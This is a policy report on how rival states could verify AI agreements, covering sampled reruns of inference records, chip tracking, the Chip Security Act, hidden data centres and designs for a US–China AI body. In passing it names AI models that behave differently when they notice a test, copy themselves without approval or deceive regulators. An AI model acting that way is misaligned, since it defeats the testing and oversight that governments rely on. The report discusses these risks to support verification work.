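Nobody needs to replay all the traffic, because the inspectors can pick records at random. If a share p of the records is false and the inspectors pick k of them, their chance of finding at least one false record is:

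1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1% of the records are false, inspectors who check 3,200 at random have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the site handles. If only 0.001% are false, the chance falls to about 3%, and the inspectors would need to check roughly 300,000 records to raise it to 95%.

The rerun takes place in a separate data centre that both sides build, maintain and guard. Neither side can read the other's data there. The host sends in the model and the sampled questions and answers. The machines check that the hashes match, then run the model on the same questions. If the site had sent out a piece of a secret model disguised as an answer, the registered model would not reproduce it.

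Two honest runs can still differ slightly, because chips round numbers in different ways. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar check for customers of commercial AI services and allows for this with a tolerance:

size of (rerun − record) ÷ size of record ≤ τ

Here the rerun and the record are lists of numbers, and τ is the largest relative difference that still counts as a match. An honest host fails the check if τ is too small, but an operator can hide information in the rounding errors if it is too large.

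Only a pass or fail result leaves the site, but even that can reveal a lot when the inspectors choose the tests. Learning whether the model can break into a particular air-defence network, for example, would give them useful intelligence. But showing the host the tests in advance would let it train the model to pass them. Harack and colleagues therefore want states to keep parts of their tests secret. They propose "meta-evaluations" to show that a secret test does what its owner claims and nothing more, though they concede that these can never be perfect.

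When a check returns a fail, somebody has to find out whether the host cheated or a machine broke down. States would need to decide in advance whether human inspectors could then look at the data. If they could, a false alarm would expose the secrets the system was meant to protect, and a suspicious host would wonder whether its rival had caused it deliberately.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes combining sealed records with random samples, and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B" until they mature. With such a proof, the host could show mathematically that it had run the declared computation, so nobody would have to rerun it.

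### How soon could states use these methods?

Three long studies have tried to estimate this. According to all three, states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but the studies differ on which methods deserve the most trust.

| | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Available soonest** | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Agreements to pool resources | Inspectors who count chips and install cameras |
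| **Needs more time** | Monitoring devices that a state cannot evade | Rules on data-centre computation: a few years | Most technical methods: years of research |
| **Evidence from staff** | Three of the six layers | Useful, but too unreliable to carry an agreement alone | Likely to be effective |
| **Security features in chips** | Potentially the most precise evidence, with severe security problems | Existing features useful; new ones slow and hard to trust | Existing chips may not withstand a determined state |

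A 2025 working paper by Baker and colleagues, which had not been formally peer reviewed, draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. It divides verification into four tasks: confirming that declared models and outputs came from the computations the host describes, confirming that those models have the properties the rule requires, accounting for all the work in known data centres, and making sure that no data centres are hidden.

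Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence for these tasks. Security features inside the chips would log what the chips do. Taps on the cables between chips would record the data they exchange, and power meters or similar sensors would show whether the declared work explains all the activity. The other layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance, and that several together would cover each other's weaknesses.

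The strength of this argument depends on how independent the layers are. If each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation and they were fully independent, six layers would expose it 98% of the time. But a small group of loyal engineers could hide a violation from whistleblower hotlines, interviewers and foreign spies alike, so the three layers that rely on people may together be little more likely to expose it than one alone. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that how well whistleblowing works depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay.

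Harack and colleagues tested their proposals against four pessimistic assumptions: that AI can easily be trained across many small sites, that better algorithms will quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work. A scheme that works under these conditions should also work in easier ones.

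They then sorted possible agreements into five families. States can already verify agreements to pool resources for a common goal, because a shared institution lets each member see how it spends them. They can also share chips or knowledge about risks, as long as the sender accepts that the recipient may misuse them. States cannot yet verify agreements to detect and respond to AI emergencies, but "maybe" could after five years of serious effort. The fifth family, rules on AI development and use, contains most of what rivals would want from an inspectorate.

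For data-centre computation, the Oxford report describes two ways to produce the sealed record. One uses confidential computing, a feature of some existing AI chips that lets a computation run without exposing its data to others. The other uses new devices on the network cables. Harack and colleagues think engineers could build and deploy such devices after as little as several months of focused work. New features inside the chips would take several years to spread, and outsiders cannot fully verify a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

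Scher and Thiergart, who wrote in November 2024, before the other two studies, mainly suggest that states can make up for missing technology by giving inspectors access. If no device can prove remotely what a group of chips is doing, inspectors can stay in the building, install cameras and monitor the cables. On this view, an agreement would be feasible even if governments needed it very soon. However, Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will, and they call a computing facility that both sides trust "a tall order".

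Giving inspectors access instead of relying on technology saves time but exposes more secrets, because an inspector who lives beside the chips sees more than a sealed gateway would reveal. A government that fears cheating might accept this, but one that believes its rival seeks domination will object to it. The quickest form of inspection is therefore the least suitable for the most distrustful states.

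All three studies conclude that hardware offers the best starting point. That may be right, but the studies are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. Miles Brundage is an author of both 2025 studies, and Scher contributed to the Oxford report. The field is also small, and its members have reviewed much the same literature.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommended building an incomplete verification system before any crisis, with legal powers and precedents that would let states close its gaps quickly when they wanted to. This advice is useful whichever technical forecast proves correct. A modest arrangement for counting chips, for example, would give states trained inspectors and agreed rules of access.

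### What engineers had built by late 2026

Amodo, a firm in Sheffield, is one of two small companies that have described their hardware in detail. It is building a pilot system to rerun AI computations, with network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. It is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and ways to wipe a machine's memory.

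Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a test site, with two servers of eight H100 chips each, that the company is setting up inside a government-funded research institute in Europe. The company will try to prove where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they are running. The institute's own team will try to break the system. Lucid won't see the attack plan in advance, and the results will be made public even if they are embarrassing.

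The arrangement is more informative than a company's demonstration of its own product, but its aims are still modest. One target is to estimate computation from power readings with an error of 10% or less. With a 10% error, three sites of 32,000 chips could together hide a training run of 10²⁶ operations, as in the earlier bookkeeping example. Lucid Computing says its system will not be "treaty-grade" and that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to a hundred thousand chips.

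Researchers have also tested a simpler device that limits how fast data can pass between groups of chips. Chips constantly exchange large updates during training, but a chip answering a question needs to send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* found in experiments that such limits separate training from answering questions. Amodo built a prototype at about the same time.

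Inspectors can use this method without ever seeing the host's code. If a training run had to exchange 2 terabytes of updates at each step over a connection of 1 gigabit a second, each step would take nearly four and a half hours, and a run needs many thousands of steps. But developers have ordinary commercial reasons to look for ways to train with much less communication, and each success will force inspectors to make the connection slower. Eventually the limit could also interfere with permitted work.

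Much else has been proposed but not built. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design for their gateway and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The jointly run data centre is also still a proposal. Lucid reports that Amodo's own review of the field found that nobody had begun hostile testing of reruns, and graded three areas as not on track: the security of the machines for reruns, the installation of network taps, and physical audits.

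These grades seem inconsistent with the Oxford report's estimate of several months, but that estimate assumed focused effort, and there has been little of it. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, an August 2026 essay by Amodo's head, estimates that less than £15 million has been spent on this research worldwide and that about 15 engineers work on it full time. Developing a single frontier model can cost many times that amount. He was asking the British government to fund the field, which gave him an interest in making it look neglected, but he also had good reason to know most of the people in it.

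Governments had given correspondingly little support. The institute that hosts Lucid's tests has public funding, and the essay urged Britain's AI Security Institute to create a verification team. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop verification tools. Around 1990 Britain practised weapons inspections on its own sensitive sites to learn whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. The essay mentions this kind of exercise as a cheap way to begin, and any government could run one in its own data centres without a partner or a treaty.

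### Nvidia, backdoors and the Chip Security Act

A device that reassures one government can alarm another. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. A backdoor is a hidden means of controlling a device or reading its data. The regulator noted that American lawmakers were calling for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors or kill switches, and the regulator published no evidence of a backdoor.

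The charge suited Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but the fear behind it had some basis. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress that May, was meant to make exported AI chips traceable so that smugglers could not divert them to China. Researchers who favour international agreements have gone further. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, and four include kill switches, which would let someone disable chips remotely. Nvidia says its chips have no kill switches, but Chinese officials can read that respected Western researchers recommend them.

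Tracking itself can be fairly discreet. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip must be within 500 km if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less. A government could learn that a chip was in Malaysia and not in China without learning which building it was in. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its reply. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location.

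An American chip industry association that includes Nvidia said in March 2026 that tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

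Eastland reported that on 30 November Nvidia announced it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for US government audits. This gives Beijing little reassurance, because it shows that an American company can make its foreign customers report to Washington and can use software to add features to chips it has already sold.

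By then the bill was close to becoming law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that in November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained the Chip Security Act and two other measures against China. One would tighten control over sales of advanced chips, and the other would press American allies to stop selling China the machines that make them. Support had grown after the Democrats won Congress that month and after a scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure from both parties for new controls.

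On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the three measures in the final defence bill. Congress still had to pass the bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a tracking or inventory system for advanced chips sent abroad. Under the version that a House committee passed in March, the department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, and "periodic on-site audits" would be enough to meet it. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that an owner who expects an audit can move smuggled chips elsewhere beforehand. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

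A more basic flaw in the act as a model for a treaty is that it works in only one direction. It would show the Commerce Department where exported chips are without showing Beijing anything about chips in Texas. The act is also part of a package intended to keep China behind. When Congress moved to attach the three measures to the defence bill in July, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If Washington later offered to use the same tracking system to verify a joint agreement, Chinese officials would already know it as a tool of containment.

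Better engineering could remove some of this suspicion. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief, which CADE summarises, calls for multilateral audits to check that verification chips have no hidden surveillance features. Harack and colleagues prefer separate devices because engineers from both countries could make them together in older, less secret factories. Baker and colleagues want any device that can also enforce a rule to need several parties' approval before it acts. A gateway that lets the host see every outgoing signal is easier to defend in Beijing than a sealed American chip controlled by an American server.

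None of this would answer China's complaint about the export controls, because a rule can favour one side even when compliance with it is measured accurately.

### What a perfect check would miss

The methods described so far apply to data centres that inspectors know about. Hidden data centres are the weakest point of a verification system, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. Satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, enough power for some 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, a site at the 10-megawatt threshold could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days.

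Records of chip sales help, but they have large gaps. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. It had located facilities holding just 15% of the total, partly because it looked only for the largest sites. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner. A secret training run with 32,000 chips would use less than 0.2% of the world's supply.

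*How to Catch a GPU* argues that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would only have to search for hidden chips once, when the agreement began. This works as long as a handful of companies make nearly all advanced chips. But that search would be the hardest part, because a state that planned to cheat could hide its chips before it signed, and a long public negotiation would give it plenty of warning.

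Hidden training sites get harder to find each year as training needs less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved annually, a site that needed 10,000 chips running for 290 days in 2026 would need only about 625 of the same chips, running for the same time, by 2030. It would draw roughly 0.6 megawatts and could easily be mistaken for an ordinary building. More groups could also break the rule.

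Checks on training also do not control what happens to a finished model. Scher and Thiergart note that monitoring its use requires knowing about every running copy. They suggest keeping the weights in closely watched data centres, secure enough that no one can take them out. This could work for a commercial model that customers reach over the internet, but it is much less practical for a drone, which must carry its model on board to keep flying when the enemy jams its radio.

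## What terms would bring rival powers into an AI body?

The United States and China are most likely to join an AI body if the other members cannot outvote them and if both accept its rules on the same day. Existing proposals follow four broad designs: a universal body under the United Nations, a club of like-minded states that others may join later, a US–China agreement that later opens to others, and two rival-led bodies that accept each other's checks. Few proposals specify every term, so the table gives the most likely version of each design.

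| | UN body | Club | US–China agreement | Two bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | All members, perhaps through a board | The founders | Both governments, each with a veto | Each bloc for itself |
| **Where it sits** | Geneva, Vienna or New York | A founder's capital | A neutral city, or each capital in turn | Shanghai and a Western city |
| **Who inspects** | International staff | National regulators, whom the club audits | Each other's officials | Each bloc's own staff |
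| **Who is bound first** | Everyone at once, unless the leaders win exemptions | The founders | Both at once | Each bloc when it chooses |
| **What members receive** | Training, equipment and a vote | Trade in AI products and chips | The other's restraint, perhaps chips | Access to both markets |
| **What outsiders lose** | Very little | Sales to members, perhaps chips | Very little at first | At least one market |

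### A universal body under the United Nations

The best argument for a universal body is that developers could not avoid its rules by moving their work to a non-member country. If a rule on large training runs covered only thirty countries, a developer could rent a data centre in a country outside the agreement. Other countries would also find a UN inspectorate's findings easier to believe, because its staff would come from many states.

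*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposed a new intergovernmental organisation that would begin as a place to debate policy and take on regulation as support grew. The paper argued that binding powers to make rules, settle disputes and enforce decisions would work better, but conceded that there was no international consensus for them. A later, stronger proposal would copy the nuclear or chemical weapons treaties, with inspectors who can enter any member state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Haydn Belfield's proposal for a "Secure Chips Agreement", a non-proliferation treaty for the most advanced AI chips.

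China is the most powerful supporter of a UN role. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) count disagreement between the US and China over that role among the main obstacles to working together. Voting rules are a large part of the problem. If each state has one vote, the US can expect more defeats like the one over the scientific panel, while a consensus rule would let China block any visit. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) leaves to future research how to balance global representation with the interests of the leading AI states.

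An AI body could borrow a compromise from the Chemical Weapons Convention. When one member demands a challenge inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote within twelve hours to stop it. That takes 31 votes, so a great power could not block an inspection with the support of only a few allies. The United States, China and Russia all accepted this rule in the 1990s, which shows that great powers will sometimes give up a veto over inspections. But no state has ever demanded a challenge inspection, and American law lets the president refuse one.

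The body's location also matters, because the host government issues the visas. In 2025 the United States refused visas to Palestinian officials who wanted to attend the UN General Assembly in New York. An inspectorate in New York or Shanghai would depend on one rival to admit the other's staff, so Geneva or Vienna would be safer.

The main objection is that the United States has said no, and a universal body could offer it little reason to reconsider. Such a body would give poorer countries training and equipment, but the United States already has the chips, models and engineers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that some researchers have given up on new agreements and institutions for the near future and would rather strengthen the existing mix of UN bodies, summits, safety institutes and standards organisations. Rivals would not have to join anything new under that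 approach, but nobody would gain a right to inspect.

### A club that certifies its members

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan for a club. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, meaning states and their regulators, and leave individual companies and models to those regulators. The founders would agree on minimum standards for civilian AI, and the organisation would then check whether each state had written them into law and was enforcing them.

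In air travel, an airline's access to a foreign market already depends partly on whether its home government meets international standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether foreign governments supervise their airlines to the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization. In May 2021 it judged Mexico's supervision inadequate, and no Mexican airline could add flights to the United States until September 2023, however safe its own planes were. The airlines therefore had a reason to press their government to improve its supervision.

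For AI, the penalty would be exclusion from trade. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and they could also stop selling those states specialised chips. The stricter version of the plan would require a state to write these bans into its own law before receiving a certificate. Sanctions often fail because each government waits for others to bear the cost. Under the stricter version, a member that ignored the bans would break its own law and risk its certificate, so governments could stop enforcing the rules only by acting together.

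The plan would appeal to countries with secrets because foreign inspectors would examine the Chinese or American regulator, and only the regulator would enter the laboratory. States without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor their companies. Trager and colleagues add that the organisation would need to take special care to prevent governments from using it to obtain frontier laboratories' technology.

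Certification can show that a state has a working system for making companies follow the rules, which is useful if the danger is a careless company. It is much weaker evidence about what the state itself is doing, because a government that wanted to hide a training run would also control the regulator. Like WAICO, the plan also leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services.

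The first members would shape the body's politics. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major players could begin and use trade policy to draw in the rest. The board would include frontier states, other states, technical experts and civil society. Unlike the Baruch Plan, this approach would bind the founders before asking anything of later members, though those members would still face standards that others had written.

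One of the plan's models, the Financial Action Task Force, includes rival powers. It sets rules against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which banks then treat with suspicion. Russia joined in 2003 and China in 2007. Both accepted rules that the Task Force's rich founding countries had already written, because access to the world's banks mattered more to them than having written the rules. But in February 2023 the Task Force suspended Russia over the invasion of Ukraine, which had little to do with money laundering controls. Chinese officials could reasonably expect an AI club to suspend China in a crisis over Taiwan.

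The threat of exclusion has also weakened since 2023. Trager and colleagues reproduce a count of significant machine-learning systems that gave the United States 16 in 2022 and China three. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy 2026) cites an analyst who said that, by mid-2026, Chinese open models had more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives companies access to many models. Airbnb reportedly used one for customer service. A ban on Chinese AI would now hurt many of the club's own companies, and it would be hard to enforce because customs officers can't tell which model an engineer used to design a pump.

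MacCarthy proposes a milder form of market access. A neutral technical body would set standards for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test every model, American or Chinese, before release, and American cloud companies and download sites could host foreign open models only if they had passed. China could build a similar system or rely on the American one.

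This might suit Beijing better than joining a club, because an auditor learns no secrets from the weights of a model that anyone can download. But the advantage may not last, as MacCarthy reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed, like the leading American companies.

Even friendly governments would struggle to agree on a common standard. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that some countries prohibit certain uses of AI outright, while others allow them under conditions. France, Germany, Singapore, Chile and Peru rely only on absolute bans. An agreement that follows one approach is hard to put into law in a country that uses the other. The countries also differ on whether a duty to report has a deadline, a named recipient and a penalty, so two states could both have a reporting law but only one with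 the details needed to enforce it.

### Washington and Beijing first

A bilateral agreement between the United States and China would need only two signatures. It would cover most frontier developers, and neither government could be outvoted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a strong precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967, and other states then negotiated changes before the treaty opened for signature in 1968. But countries outside the first talks may resent the result. India objected that the treaty favoured states that already had nuclear weapons, and it never joined. Russia, which complains about AI rules made by a handful of states, could object to a US–China agreement on the same grounds.

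The order of steps would need more care than it received in 1946. If both sides took small steps at the same time, neither would have to go first. For example, each country could host one visit to a data centre in the same week, and either government could end the arrangement afterwards.

Experts who follow the talks expect something even more modest. At a Brookings Institution event in October 2026, Kyle Chan suggested "selective sharing", starting with incidents that were already public, according to *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted technical exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they notice a test. Neither idea requires a promise of restraint. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now because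 the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate. He preferred standards and guidelines.

Camp and Bachman recommended official talks on military uses of AI and more scientists in unofficial dialogues. Trump and Xi have since discussed military AI, but adding scientists to the unofficial dialogues would probably do more for verification, because someone has to work out what would count as evidence of human control.

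### What rivals can safely work on together

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues compared four kinds of joint work in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* For each, they asked whether cooperation might advance dangerous AI in general, help the rival in particular, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage.

| Joint work | Example | A risk they identify | Judgement |
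|---|---|---|---|
| Research on verification | Proving how much compute a training run used | A partner hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Less difficult |
| Protocols and best practices | A common definition of an AI incident | States promote standards that favour their own companies | Less difficult |
| Shared infrastructure | A joint computing centre for safety research | A partner plants a back door or uses the chips for something else | More difficult |
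| Evaluations | Tests for dangerous abilities | Test methods also make the rival's models better | More difficult |

Joint evaluations are difficult because testers look for ways to bring out a model's best performance, so they can learn the most it can do. Early researchers found, for example, that telling a model to think step by step improved its answers on many tasks. A rival that learned a new method like this in a joint test could immediately use it on its own models. Tests for false or biased answers are less sensitive, so the two countries could begin with those.

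Research on verification is safer because verification usually confirms something the parties have already declared. A method for measuring compute does not make anyone's model more capable. Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against hidden flaws by publishing the code and paying outsiders to find mistakes. They also describe how the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs in the early 1960s for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. American officials could explain the early locks without revealing how the weapons worked, and both countries were safer if neither had an accident.

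The ranking seems sensible, though several of its authors work on verification and had some reason to find verification suitable. The ranking also concerns research, and two governments could spend years developing a good inspection method together and still refuse to be inspected with it.

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects the two countries might discuss by reading 44 of their policy and company documents in the original languages. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Both sides worried, for example, about unreliable systems and users who are told too little about the AI they are using.

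These results are more useful for predicting low-stakes talks between regulators than for predicting whether states would accept inspections. The documents mostly explain how each government wants companies at home to behave, and we cannot infer from agreement that AI should be reliable whether Beijing would open a data centre to inspectors. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and one of the most important American sources was an executive order by President Biden that Trump has since revoked.

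Scientists from both countries have gone further than their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Western and Chinese researchers, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. They called for coordinated global action at Ditchley Park in England in 2023. The next year in Beijing, they proposed red lines, including bans on AI systems that copy themselves without human approval or deceive regulators. Their Venice statement of September 2024 called for verification research that would let states check safety claims by developers, and potentially by other states, funded by many governments and donors to keep the work independent.

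By signing the statement, the Chinese signatories supported checks on states as well as companies. Their support matters because several of them advise their government, though none can negotiate for it. The statement also called for research into verification but did not offer any particular laboratory for inspection.

Chinese researchers have also argued that nobody can assess a model's safety properly without access to it. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), officials in Washington can easily hear this as a request for American technology. Both interpretations may be right, because the access an honest evaluator needs would also be useful to a spy.

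### Who can speak for each government?

Even if Trump and Xi wanted inspections, they might have trouble finding people to negotiate them. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, where few officials both know how to test advanced models and have the authority to commit their government.

Most of the testing expertise in the United States is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The center has no power over companies and tests models only by voluntary agreement. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations for a time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the talks with China, but his department has a small staff for the job and little history with AI. The NSA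 has both influence and expertise, but it would be a poor choice for reassuring a Chinese government that fears American espionage.

China's foreign ministry can discuss principles but cannot give orders to the security services, the armed forces or the industrial planners. The China AI Safety and Development Association is not an exact counterpart to the American center, because it is a network of institutes and does not test models itself. One of its more capable members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist.

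The first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, show how such talks can go wrong. Diplomats and White House staff ran them with little technical help, and the channel closed when the American administration changed. Asia Society expects the new process to take at least a year or two and to produce several small arrangements instead of one treaty.

Biological, chemical and nuclear risks seem a promising place to start. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear dangers in a top-secret setting since April 2024, and China's safety framework lists the same kinds of misuse. Neither government wants chatbots to help terrorists. Both also list cyberattacks as a risk, but each suspects the other of carrying them out.

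Weak institutions may result from governments' reluctance to reach an agreement as much as they cause it. The United States set up an agency for on-site inspections in January 1988, a month after Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, and its inspectors were at Soviet bases by July. Governments that want an agreement badly enough can build the institutions quickly. An AI body would probably be harder to set up because few people understand frontier models, whereas people already knew how to identify missiles.

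### Two bodies that accept each other's checks

Almost nobody advocates two rival AI bodies, but states have been moving toward them. China leads WAICO, and the safety institutes of the United States and its partners have their own network. If each bloc certified its own developers and accepted the other's certificates, neither would have to admit the other's inspectors or serve under the other's chairman. Each could choose its own headquarters and voting rules.

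International arrangements for recognising certificates already let customers in one country rely on product tests done by a laboratory in another. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national AI rules, counts membership of such arrangements as a sign that a country is ready for cross-border work on AI. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, suggests that the United States and China could approve common standards for accepting each other's AI assessments. Both countries already assess some systems at home, so they would have existing work to build on.

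Aviation gives an idea of how well mutual recognition might work in AI. In 2017 the American and Chinese aviation authorities agreed on procedures for accepting each other's safety approvals. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, two days before the United States did. The American authority cleared it to fly again in November 2020, but Chinese airlines did not resume flying passengers on it until January 2023. The arrangement survived because each side could stop relying on the other's approvals when it had doubts.

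Unlike a faulty aircraft, whose defects eventually show, a secret training run may never be discovered. A certificate from the rival's own bloc is least convincing about whether the rival is cheating, which is the question that matters most. The Soviet Union made this complaint about Euratom, under which West Germany's allies would be inspecting West Germany.

A 1973 agreement resolved this by letting Euratom continue to inspect its members while giving the IAEA the right to verify Euratom's findings with its own measurements. A similar agreement on AI could let each bloc rerun a small random sample of the other's tests. But neither WAICO nor the safety institutes' network currently has inspectors whose work the other could sample.

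### Should Washington offer chips for inspection?

Access to advanced chips is the strongest inducement the United States can offer, and the one many Americans least want to use. Beijing has admitted American officials and auditors before when Chinese companies stood to gain, and the IAEA attracted many of its members by similarly offering benefits in exchange for inspections. If a body offered chips to every state that accepted inspectors, it would at least answer the charge that its rules existed to keep China behind.

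In the illustrative figures used earlier, a government that expected both cheating and espionage valued joining at −4.4. Chips worth 5 to that government would raise the value to 0.6, and it would join. Suppose the government offering the chips valued an agreement at 3.8. If it lost 3 by supplying them, it would still come out 0.8 ahead, but if it lost 5, it would end up 1.2 behind and should keep them. A bargain is therefore possible only if the chips are worth more to the recipient than the supplier loses by giving them up. Ordinary trade routinely meets that condition, but a contest for supremacy may not, because officials in Washington could count every gain in Chinese power as an equal American loss.

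Opponents also point out that China could undo its side of the exchange more easily than the United States could. It could quickly send the inspectors home and keep the chips for years. Promising to deliver the chips only after several years of good behaviour would protect the United States, but China would then have to trust an American government that had not yet been elected. In December 2026, Congress was also close to enacting tighter controls, so a president who offered to relax them might be unable to deliver.

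Some American officials would sell more chips without asking for inspections. Werbach describes a view inside the Trump administration that the United States gains influence when the world runs American models on American hardware, because customers are easier to control than competitors. This argument is less persuasive because Chinese authorities have encouraged their companies to buy domestic chips to avoid depending on American hardware.

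The lead Washington is protecting is also of uncertain value. China Daily reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from 15% early in the year. Other rankings show a much wider gap. If the gap is closer to 3%, the controls are failing to hold China back and Washington would give up little by trading them. Supporters would answer that distillation explains much of the progress, and that China still needs chips to run its models for hundreds of millions of people.

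Rented computing power would be a better offer than chips. Chinese companies could use advanced chips in a third country, in data centres that inspectors from both sides could visit. The owner could cut off access if China stopped cooperating, which would tie access to continued inspections. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad blocks this option, although a later agreement could exempt inspected sites.

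Washington has made access to American models a less attractive offer, though it may seem just as easy to withdraw. In 2026 it used export controls to decide who could use some of these models, and MacCarthy thinks other countries will now worry that they could lose access to a model overnight and without explanation. Any state that joined a body to get American AI would want a guarantee that Washington couldn't cut off access during an unrelated dispute.

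### If one leading power stays out

The absence of the United States or China would weaken some of an AI body's rules more than others. A company that secures its model weights against theft is safer whatever its rivals do. Testing models for dangerous behaviour before release also helps regardless of what rivals do, as does reporting incidents so that others can repair the same flaw. Countries could benefit from agreeing on these measures even if China or the United States did not join.

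If the United States accepted a limit on AI training and China did not, the limit would slow only the United States, and even excellent inspections could not change that. Very few governments would abide by a one-sided limit for long.

The treaty banning anti-personnel mines gives some idea of what would happen if major powers stayed out of an AI body. More than 160 states joined the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never did. It still reduced the production and use of mines for two decades, partly because most members had no urgent need for them. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided in 2025 to leave the treaty, because Russia had kept its mines and now looked likely to attack them.

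The Non-Proliferation Treaty could limit the spread of nuclear weapons without China and France, which stayed outside it for its first 22 years, as long as they didn't give bombs to other countries. An AI body could have a similar purpose, such as keeping the most dangerous models away from terrorists and smaller states. But if a power outside the body published the weights of such a model, the members' controls on their own models would no longer matter much.
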